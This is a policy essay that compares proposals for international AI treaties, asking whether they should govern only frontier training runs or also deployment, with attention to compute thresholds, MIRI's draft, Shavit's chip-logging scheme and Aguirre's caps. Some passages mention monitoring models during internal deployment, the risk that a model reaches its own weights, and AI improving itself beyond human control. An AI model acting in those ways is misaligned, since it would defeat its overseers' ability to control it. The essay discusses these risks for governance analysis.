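# Limiting International AI Agreements to Training and Leaving Deployment to National Law

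## Training, deployment and the proposed division of authority

Proposals for international control of advanced artificial intelligence differ over how much of a model's life a treaty should cover. Some would create a training-only regime, in which an international agreement covers only the training of the largest models and each country decides how people may release and use the finished models within its borders. Such a regime depends on a distinction between making a model and using it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls these stages development, which includes designing, training and enhancing a model, and deployment, which means running it to do work.

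In practice, models go through more steps than just training and deployment, and different companies act at each step. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, went through all the usual steps except the publication of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

### From chips to a trained model

Work on a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, begins with specialised chips. "Compute" refers to both these chips and the computation they supply. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a few companies design the chips, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading ones, mostly in Taiwan. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three firms make most of the high-speed memory. Despite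 this concentration, the five biggest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. The Next Web (2026) reported that Nvidia supplied the chips for Astra and the data-centre company Crusoe built the campus in Abilene, Texas. Several firms besides the developer therefore know about a large project before any training starts.

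Pretraining comes next. In this first stage of training a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run to date, on more than 100,000 chips at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Engineers count the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a speed. As an illustration, take 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

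10^5 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Anyone who knows the number of chips used in a training run, their top speed and the length of the run can calculate the most compute it could have used, without seeing the data or the code. This is why regulators are drawn to compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a rule applies.

The European Union's AI Act sets such a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, from about a dozen developers, in a list that stops in mid-2025. The largest with a numerical estimate was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Many of these figures are rough. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also could not rule out that another 22 models met the threshold.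 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold covers more models each year, even if the group of companies training the largest ones stays small.

Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to change how a model behaves and what it can do. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards the better ones. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length before they answer. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that post-training typically needed much less compute than pretraining, but it is now more than finishing work. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports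 that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove the gains in its models for 18 months. The same few developers post-train closed models in the same kind of data centre, but anyone with enough chips can post-train a model whose weights are published.

### From a trained model to its users

Testing starts before training ends and involves a few outside specialists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability, meaning that, with the right tools and access, it can find and develop ways to exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to expose their weaknesses, worked with OpenAI on some of the tests. Anthropic had METR, an independent evaluator, examine Claude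 Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic set the tests for their own models and decided how to respond to the results.

A model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, and this stage is known as internal deployment. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits its developers set, before anyone in the company could use it. After a period of restricted use, the company made Astra more broadly available to its staff as a coding agent. Automated monitoring covered all work in which the model used tools, and alerted people who could stop it. Internal deployment fits badly into a scheme that separates training from deployment, because the model can already do valuable work but no customer has bought it, so laws that apply to the sale of a product do not cover it. Sastry and colleagues warn that some dangers may be worse during internal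 deployment than after release, because a model inside the company may more easily reach private code and its own weights.

The next stage is offering the model to the public. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and services such as ChatGPT do this on a huge scale. OpenAI offered Astra first to selected business customers. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, paying ChatGPT users, software developers who connect to OpenAI's systems, and customers of Amazon Web Services would follow within days. Public release increases the number of actors from a few companies to a large part of the world. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and inference took roughly half of its compute in 2025.

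One training run can also lead to several different releases. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that the company launched Fable 5 for general use, and that it passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A regulator of deployment therefore had two products with different risks to consider, although an inspector of training would have had only one model to examine.

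Some developers publish the weights instead, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The best open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models, by the measure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nobody keeps a record of who runs such a model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

### Who would govern what

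An international body could hold several powers over training, of very different strengths. The weakest is a right to be notified. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to tell their government about training above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. A treaty could send similar reports to an international secretariat. Requiring approval would go further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a system in which national regulators assess and approve frontier runs in advance, overseen by an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

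*Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further still. It would let an international agency monitor the training runs that countries declare, demand checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues discuss a technical version, which they call speculative, in which cryptographic controls would let a large run start only if several parties agreed.

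The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of which power to grant. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, would require monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, forbid post-training above 10^23 and forbid all training above 10^24, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The last limit is a tenth of the European threshold and would have ruled out all 33 models on Epoch AI's list. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent runs above a critical size. International control of training can therefore range from a filing requirement for companies to a ban on the industry's main activity.

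Deployment, by contrast, already falls under many national laws, much of it older than the technology. A medical regulator can refuse to let a hospital use a diagnostic program. Financial supervisors can question how a bank scores loan applicants, and privacy authorities can fine a company for misusing personal data. Courts and legislatures decide what counts as defamation or unlawful political advertising, and whether the police may use facial recognition on crowds. Sastry and colleagues note that states regulate most industries at this stage, by barring products that fail a standard or making manufacturers pay for the harm they cause. Heim and colleagues think penalties after the event suit many problems with AI, especially misuse. They would reserve advance controls for cases such as catastrophe, where the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Much of the reasoning for dividing authority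 between international and national bodies rests on this distinction, although the severity of a harm is a separate matter from the stage at which it arises.

Under the proposal, a treaty would require countries to submit every training run above an agreed compute threshold to an international body with defined powers to receive notice of runs, approve them, monitor them or halt them. Each country would keep full authority over the release and use of trained models on its own territory.

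The objection to a treaty confined to training is that it would miss much of what makes international control worth having. On this view, most harm so far has come from the use of models, developers can now add dangerous capability outside the large training runs such a treaty would cover, and one country's lax release rules can injure people in another.

Published plans draw the line in different places. MIRI's draft covers post-training, and the fuller version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) would also prohibit some research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on large pretraining runs as a compromise. It argues that countries should ideally restrict dangerous pretraining, post-training and inference, but that too little is yet known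 about the dangers to make this workable. It adds that the size of a run will probably not remain an adequate proxy for danger.

No binding international regime for AI training exists as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose is missing.

### The questions in dispute

Supporters and critics of a training-only regime disagree partly about values, such as how much power an international body should have, and partly about four matters of fact.

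One question is whether outsiders can observe training more easily than deployment. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, whereas running a single copy of a finished model takes comparatively few, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that any regulator could reliably find all the copies. But inspectors who can see a data centre can't necessarily tell whether it is being used for training. Epoch AI estimates that the leading frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and inspectors would need some way to learn how the rest is being used.

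Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from deployment. Heim and colleagues point out that computers serving customers need constant internet traffic, while those training a model mostly read data stored on site. This difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce outputs to learn from them. If training and deployment look alike from outside, a developer could train a model while claiming to deploy one.

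The third dispute is over how much of the risk comes from large training runs. AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, exceeded human performance with fewer than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, about a hundredth of that used for models like GPT-4. A threshold set for frontier models would not cover a dangerous system of that size. Approving a training run also would not prevent a fraudster from misusing the resulting model.

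National law would have to handle whatever the treaty left out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that it could. Somebody could release an AI-designed biological or chemical agent far from where it was designed, and propaganda or fraudulent messages can reach people in any country. Economists call this kind of harm a cross-border externality, because the country that decides what to allow does not bear all of the harm.

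The division of authority also depends on what states would accept. Oversight of training would affect few companies, but it would bring outsiders close to their most valuable secrets. For that reason, Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators, rather than international inspectors, deal with the firms. Oversight of deployment could extend to governments' own use of AI, and *Treaty-Following AI* lists the intrusiveness of monitoring states' AI agents among the hurdles to any agreement. Acceptance depends heavily on the US and Chinese governments, since ten of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list are American or Chinese.

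## The case for an international regime confined to training

The case for confining a treaty to training starts from a physical difference. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which people can copy and send abroad in minutes, whereas the chips that train a frontier model are bulky, expensive and very hard to make. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts are familiar, and at its strongest it runs like this:

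1. Compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Inspectors can detect large concentrations of chips, governments can keep chips from people, anyone can count them, and only a few companies make them.
2. Few companies or governments can train a frontier model.
3. A frontier model can't harm anyone until somebody has trained it, so every such harm depends on an earlier training run.
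4. Deployment involves countless users and many sectors with their own regulators. It also raises questions on which countries disagree, such as what people may say about their government.
5. States consent more readily to narrow duties than to broad ones.

An international body should therefore govern large training runs, and each country should decide what happens afterwards.

### How well the premises hold

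The claims about compute come mostly from Sastry and colleagues, who compared it with the other ingredients of AI. They argue that frontier training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Compute is excludable because a government can physically stop someone from obtaining a chip, and quantifiable because chips have known speeds, memories and connections. They rated compute high on all three properties and on supply chain concentration, but rated a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability.

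The best reason to act at the training stage is that training a model takes far more hardware than running or storing it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that training is much easier to restrain than inference. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once the weights exist, a government may have no way to prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. How well detection works in practice, especially at smaller sites, is a separate question.

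The quantifiability of compute is a weaker advantage than it sounds, because although chips are easy to count, a treaty would limit the compute that goes into a particular model, and governments currently rely on developers to report that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found this reliance in all three jurisdictions whose compute thresholds it examined. None had an independent technical means of checking that a reported figure was right or that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Sastry and colleagues themselves note that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised.

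The second premise holds at the frontier, where about a dozen developers account for the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, frontier runs will move beyond the reach of all but the richest companies and states if costs keep rising. But each year more organisations can build a model at a given dangerous level of ability, because better methods reduce the compute required. A treaty aimed at dangerous models will eventually have to cover more organisations than the few at the frontier.

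Training is a useful point of control because every frontier model must go through it before it can spread. The fact that harm requires prior training proves little else, because it is true by definition. Sastry and colleagues compare controls at this stage with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. They also explain why rules on deployment would be inadequate without rules on development. Criminals or hostile states could steal a model and run it where no regulator would look. A regulator that watched only very large or sensitive deployments would also miss a small one with large effects, such as a single user who designs a pathogen and shares the design. These are reasons to regulate development as well as deployment, and Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for frontier AI to include both.

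Deployment is also less scattered than the fourth premise suggests. Most people use frontier models through a few large services, and Sastry and colleagues observe that a significant fraction of the compute for both developing and deploying such models sits in a relatively small number of data centres. Regulators could supervise this part of deployment in much the same way as training. They could not supervise private copies of open models, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers it ethically unacceptable to police personal computers to find them.

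Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states will be more likely to join an agreement, and less likely to break it, if it preserves their sovereignty. This offers some support for narrow duties, though Finke is mainly concerned with a state's ability to leave when its view of the risks changes. But Finke also notes that states accepted nuclear inspections, which were costly and intruded on their sovereignty to an unprecedented degree, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Fear may therefore affect consent more than how narrow the duties are.

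### From observable training to training alone

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that training is a convenient place to regulate, not that it needs an international regime or that deployment should be free of one.

The need for an international regime is easier to defend than limiting it to training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A country that restrains its developers therefore gains little safety unless others do the same.

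Leaving deployment out is harder to justify. Someone who wants a treaty to cover only training must also believe the following:

6. What inspectors can learn about a training run is a good guide to how dangerous the model will be.
7. Developers can't add much danger after the supervised run, or outside it.
8. Countries can deal separately with the harm that approved models cause, including harm that crosses borders.
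9. International duties on deployment would cost more, in intrusion and lost signatures, than they would prevent.

Observing training more closely doesn't help establish the last two, and even the people who draft training limits have doubts about the sixth. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They use compute instead because it is available and easy to measure.

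Barnett offers a way around several of these difficulties. He would permit inference on existing systems because, if a treaty stops anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, the world can tolerate people freely running the models in circulation. This reasoning would no longer hold if someone did train such a model. Barnett thinks that governments would then have to monitor inference too, down to the small clusters capable of running the model, and that this might be prohibitively difficult.

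Barnett defines such a model broadly, as any system that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build one that could, or become either through modification. In August 2026, Barnett judged that existing systems did not meet this definition. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated at its Critical level of cyber capability. Whether that capability amounts to catastrophic danger is debatable, but the assumption that makes free deployment acceptable is now much less secure.

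Barnett's reasoning is also in tension with the hope that states will accept narrow duties, because the training-only regime they are most likely to accept does the least to justify leaving deployment alone. States would find it much easier to accept a treaty that only requires developers to report large training runs than one that bans dangerous training. But a ban gives a government some reason to let people use the models that remain, while a reporting requirement gives it none, because the dangerous models would still exist.

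### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's November 2025 draft agreement takes the strict approach. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its Executive Council, which other countries could later join. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

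The draft sorts training runs by size. The right-hand column below shows how long a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored facility.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, advance approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
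| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 10 weeks |

These times assume that each chip sustains about 10^15 FLOP per second, or half its top speed in a low-precision number format:

10^22 FLOP ÷ (16 × 10^15 FLOP per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 7 days

The owner of a small private cluster, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, could therefore cross the reporting threshold undetected but would have to run it continuously for two years to reach the banned level. The rules would rarely affect hobbyists.

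In the middle band, a government would have to report each run before it started and supply the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The Technical Body could then demand checkpoints and order a pause.

The ban starts slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier in 2025. One of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because a given amount of compute yields a more capable model each year.

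The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many developers had published the weights. No treaty could recall those copies, so the draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training and forbids large amounts of it.

People could keep using the AI they had when the agreement began, including the existing versions of ChatGPT. The Technical Body could also permit larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine. The draft resembles a training-only regime in that it would freeze the creation of more capable general models but leave the use of current ones mostly to national law.

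But it goes beyond training in other ways. Article I prohibits deploying superintelligence as well as developing it. More important in practice, the draft would bring nearly all AI chips under supervision, whatever their owners did with them. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into declared facilities. Inspectors would have continuous access to those facilities, along with cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. They could limit the connections between chips so that the chips could run models but not train them. If inspectors could not rule out prohibited work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would watch even a company that only served models to customers and had never trained one, though perhaps less closely than a company whose data centres had trained frontier models.

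Scher and colleagues accept this because they see no other way to know that a data centre is not training a model. Checking what an existing model is being asked to do would be even harder, and they leave that out for now. They say governments will have to control inference as well once a model can cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research.

The draft also restricts research. A limit on compute alone would not stop progress, as Finke points out, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained within the limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 after a little over four years:

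3^4.2 ≈ 100

A model that the draft would ban today could then emerge from a run too small to need a report. Barnett cites estimates of this yearly factor ranging from 3 to 60, and at 60 the same change would take about 14 months. Lowering the threshold to keep pace would eventually mean inspecting ordinary computers. The draft therefore forbids or supervises research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, spread it across many small sites, or produce better AI chips. It would not restrict research on specific applications. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

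MIRI describes training thresholds alone as "a solid start", but its suggested path to an agreement begins with other steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home, with verified limits on training coming later. If MIRI is right about this sequence, some rules on the use of AI are easier to agree on than rules on training, at least when they are promises that nobody has to verify.

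### The companion treaty and Shavit's scheme

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Article IV uses the same thresholds as MIRI's draft but distributes power differently. Countries would report training runs in the middle band to an international agency, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. The agency could extend its review repeatedly, though a country could appeal against excessive delay. Exemptions would need a two-thirds vote of an executive council. In MIRI's draft, silence would never count as approval, and the United States and China could each block a run or an exemption.

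The two texts also treat information about declared runs differently. The companion treaty's agency would keep this information to itself unless it found a violation, while MIRI's Technical Body would share it with Washington and Beijing so that each could check on the other.

These details could matter more to a third country than the number of subjects the treaty covers. If France or India signed MIRI's draft, it would give two foreign powers a veto over its larger AI projects. The premise about consent to narrow duties does not account for the fact that a duty on a narrow subject can still take a great deal of authority away from a state.

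Like MIRI's draft, the companion treaty extends beyond training. Its Article VIII restricts research into frontier methods that would improve the efficiency of AI "development, deployment, or use". That wording could cover a technique that only made finished models cheaper to run. MIRI's later version is narrower and covers research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification.

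Shavit's scheme comes closest to pure control of training, although it is a method of checking rules rather than a treaty. It is meant to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips to break agreed training rules, without making developers reveal their data or models. It has three parts:

- Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
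- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors take a random sample of chips and check, partly by repeating some of the training, that the recorded runs would have produced the snapshots.
- Countries that make chips account for each one, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

Sampling keeps the work manageable. Suppose that 1% of a company's chips had taken part in a forbidden run, and that the log of any such chip would reveal it. Inspectors who examined 300 chips at random would find at least one of them with a probability of

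1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The same number of inspections would do for a company with 10,000 chips or a million, provided that the guilty share was the same.

Besides the size of a run, Shavit's inspectors could verify whether the training data contained code for cyberattacks, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how the model scored on agreed tests. A treaty could combine these facts, for example by limiting the test scores of any model given more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning in writing code. Together, they would be a better guide to danger than compute alone, although Shavit acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict a model's abilities from them.

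The scheme covers only training. It can't detect copied weights, small training runs or modest changes to large models, and Shavit expects society to need other laws against misuse. But Shavit also suggests that a government or international body could approve a training run on condition that the developer agrees to follow later rules on how people use the model. An agency with no formal power over deployment could then set terms for it, because a developer that refused would not be allowed to train the model. A treaty meant to leave deployment to national law would have to prohibit such conditions.

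### How few authors defend the pure form

Very few authors argue that international rules should cover only training. Those who make the best case for governing training usually want something more, or leave out deployment for reasons that may stop applying. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes fairly close to a training-only proposal, since its stated aim is to prevent training runs above a critical size. So does *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of development above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. But the institutes would also oversee audits of a developer's information security and governance, which affect how safely it handles a model after training.

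Other plans use training compute to decide which models a treaty covers, and then control what people do with those models. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above 10^24 FLOP. Countries could add their own rules but could not allow a model above the cap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says that the national regimes under its international agency might also require usage reports and audits of data centres.

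Enforcement methods also tend to extend beyond training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals that rely on controlling hardware. Seven would place inspectors in data centres, seven would keep a register of chip locations, and only two would license developers or users. Inspectors and registers cover chips whether they are used to train a model or to serve customers. Some proposals would also cap chip speeds, which would limit use as well as training.

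*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concentrates on pretraining, but Scher and Thiergart treat a limit on training as an imprecise substitute for the limit on dangerous development and deployment that they would prefer. Ideally, a developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe, and an international body would have to accept it.

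They chose pretraining partly because its size is sometimes a rough guide to risk and because laws such as the EU's AI Act already use it. It also gave them a clear example for comparing verification methods. They say their example goals are not necessarily the most desirable, so the choice is weak evidence for a treaty that stops at training. They think many policy goals depend on monitoring every running copy of a model, and they see promise in doing this by never letting the weights leave a closely watched data centre. A country free to set its own release rules could decline to do that.

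## The case for international control that reaches deployment

A treaty that covered deployment would limit a country's freedom to set its own release rules. Its supporters accept most of the reasons for supervising training, but they doubt that a government can protect its people from a powerful model once another country has allowed its use. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argue that developing and deploying powerful systems both create cross-border externalities. They think national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad, and accidents and misuse can cause harm abroad.

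Plans based on this reasoning vary widely in scope. A broad regime would regulate both the building and running of powerful systems. A narrow one would control training and only the few deployment decisions that can seriously harm other countries.

### Limits on size and speed

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute sets out a detailed plan for governments to prevent both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would cap the compute used to train AI and the speed at which it runs. He is concerned partly because AI already helps improve itself, and he expects that once it matches human AI researchers, its abilities will probably grow beyond human control. That danger comes from running a model after its developer has trained it.

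A limit on total training compute does little about this. The total stops growing when training ends, and the developer may then run the model for years on as many chips as it can find. A limit on FLOP per second, by contrast, applies to a cluster whether its chips are training a model or running one. A system that ran for a year at 10^20 FLOP per second, the highest speed Aguirre would allow, would perform

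10^20 FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP

This is more than three times the compute he would allow for training, and a rule on training alone would count none of it.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, also limits both quantities. It comes from the campaign group ControlAI and aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in the two plans. The chip counts and times below assume that an H100 sustains 10^15 FLOP per second.

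| | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|
| Training that needs permission | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Prohibited training | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
| Speed that needs permission | Above 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) | Above 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
| Prohibited speed | Above 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | Above 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) |
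| Time to reach the training ban at the highest legal speed | 116 days | 3.2 years |

If regulators applied the speed limits to training clusters, Aguirre's limit would barely slow a developer, who could reach the banned total in under four months. The same run would take more than three years under the limit in *A Narrow Path*, so that limit would stop most such projects even if nobody counted the total correctly. No run had reached 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre published his plan in March 2025, but the largest runs since then, such as GPT-6 Astra's, may be close to the proposed ban.

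The plans apply their limits on computing speed to different things. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments, applies a threshold of 10^17 FLOP per second to cloud companies and data centres, which would need a licence and have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Aguirre's cap applies to the output of an AI system. In *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, he divides the compute that went into each new output by the time since the last one, counting only computation that could have affected the result. Ten thousand AI agents that read one another's work would therefore count as one very fast system, while a million customers' separate conversations would not.

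For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre also offers the shortcut of using the cluster's total speed. For a popular service, this would count all customers' use together and give a far higher figure. Regulators would have to choose which method to use, because the choice could decide whether a service with hundreds of millions of users was legal.

His accounting also closes some gaps in an ordinary training threshold. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the total includes both the original training compute and the fine-tuning compute. If it trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique known as distillation, the small model's total includes the compute that trained the large one. Experiments that a person reviews and discards don't count toward the total.

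Aguirre would enforce the caps with security features in the chips. A chip would perform a set amount of training or inference and then stop until it received a new cryptographic permission, so whoever issued the permissions could switch a model off by withholding them. The United States would begin alone, with a pause on runs above the cap and a licensing system at home. It would then negotiate with China and any other country that makes advanced chips to create an agency for both training and "execution", meaning the running of models. Data-centre operators would report their computation to their own government and to the agency. Limits agreed through the agency would have legal force in each member country. The agency could lower them as algorithms improved or raise them if developers could prove their systems safe.

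Even this plan leaves most deployment decisions to individual countries. Aguirre separates what governments must prevent, chiefly runaway superintelligence, from what they must manage, such as the powerful general systems already in use. Prevention has to be international because a developer can escape a local ban by moving, but management is mostly national. Below the caps, a system that is strong in two of three traits (autonomy, generality and intelligence) would need a safety case and independent audits, approved by the authorities wherever people could use it. Above the caps, both training and deployment would be illegal everywhere. Aguirre hopes that later agreements will make some of the safety rules international.

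A good practical reason for this split is that rival governments can agree on a count of FLOP more easily than on whether a particular model is safe to release. *International Agreements on AI Safety* found that in many proposals, test results would determine whether a developer could continue with a model or deploy it. But small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that such tests can't yet certify a system as safe. They work better as a filter, since a model that can't answer hard questions about biology probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but one that can answer them may or may not be able to help. An international body that approved individual releases would have to make many disputed judgements of this kind.

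Some plans would accept that burden for the most dangerous systems. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) would leave low-risk AI without coordinated international rules and have countries license higher-risk AI under common standards. It would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop and run very high-risk AI. No country would possess such a system, so none would have its own rules for releasing one.

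### OpenAI's division by type of risk

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on "degrees of deployment and levels of security".

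OpenAI didn't define "degrees of deployment", but the phrase suggests that the authority could limit how widely a model is deployed. It might let a company use a model internally or offer it to selected customers, but forbid the company to offer it to the general public or publish the weights. These decisions come after training, so OpenAI's proposal wasn't limited to training.

OpenAI's statement also said that the agency should focus on existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Rules about what a chatbot may say and limits on how many people may use a dangerous model both govern deployment. OpenAI proposed leaving the first to national governments and giving the second to an international authority, because it divided their powers by type of risk rather than between training and deployment.

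The capability threshold also limited the agency's authority, because companies and open-source projects could develop models below it without licences or audits. OpenAI considered the risks of 2023's systems, including its own products, comparable to those of other Internet technologies. The exemption suited OpenAI's business. Because OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold, it is unclear whether the agency would have had authority over GPT-6 Astra, despite that model's Critical rating for cyber capability.

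OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults for AI systems", which fits less well with leaving speech to each country. Those defaults surely include what a model will say unless its user changes the settings, and a worldwide vote on that would override national choices. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to design such a process, so the passage is better evidence of what OpenAI hoped for than of a power it wanted the agency to have.

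OpenAI thought that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and might fail even then. This helps explain why the agency it proposed needed a say over deployment. If companies are going to build such systems, somebody has to control how they use them. Scher and colleagues can leave current uses alone because their agreement would ban superintelligence.

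### Deployment decisions that affect other countries

The narrow version applies OpenAI's division by risk to four matters: publishing weights, using models internally for AI research, running inference on a very large scale, and reporting serious incidents. The list draws on several authors, none of whom proposes it in exactly this form. For the first three, the test is whether one country's decision could cause grave harm in other countries that had no say in it and could not protect themselves with their own laws. Incident reporting is included because other countries need the warning.

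Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is the clearest case for international control of deployment. A company needs permission from at most one government, but nobody can recall the copies that spread abroad. Approving the training run isn't enough, because inspectors may have assumed that the model's safeguards would stay in place, and anyone with a copy can try to remove them. In the *How to not build AGI* chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says regulators should assume that people will remove any safeguard they can, and he gives open models no exemption from safety rules. Under his system, authorities must approve a model wherever people can use it, so any country could veto the publication of weights anywhere. That problem is a reason for countries to settle the question jointly.

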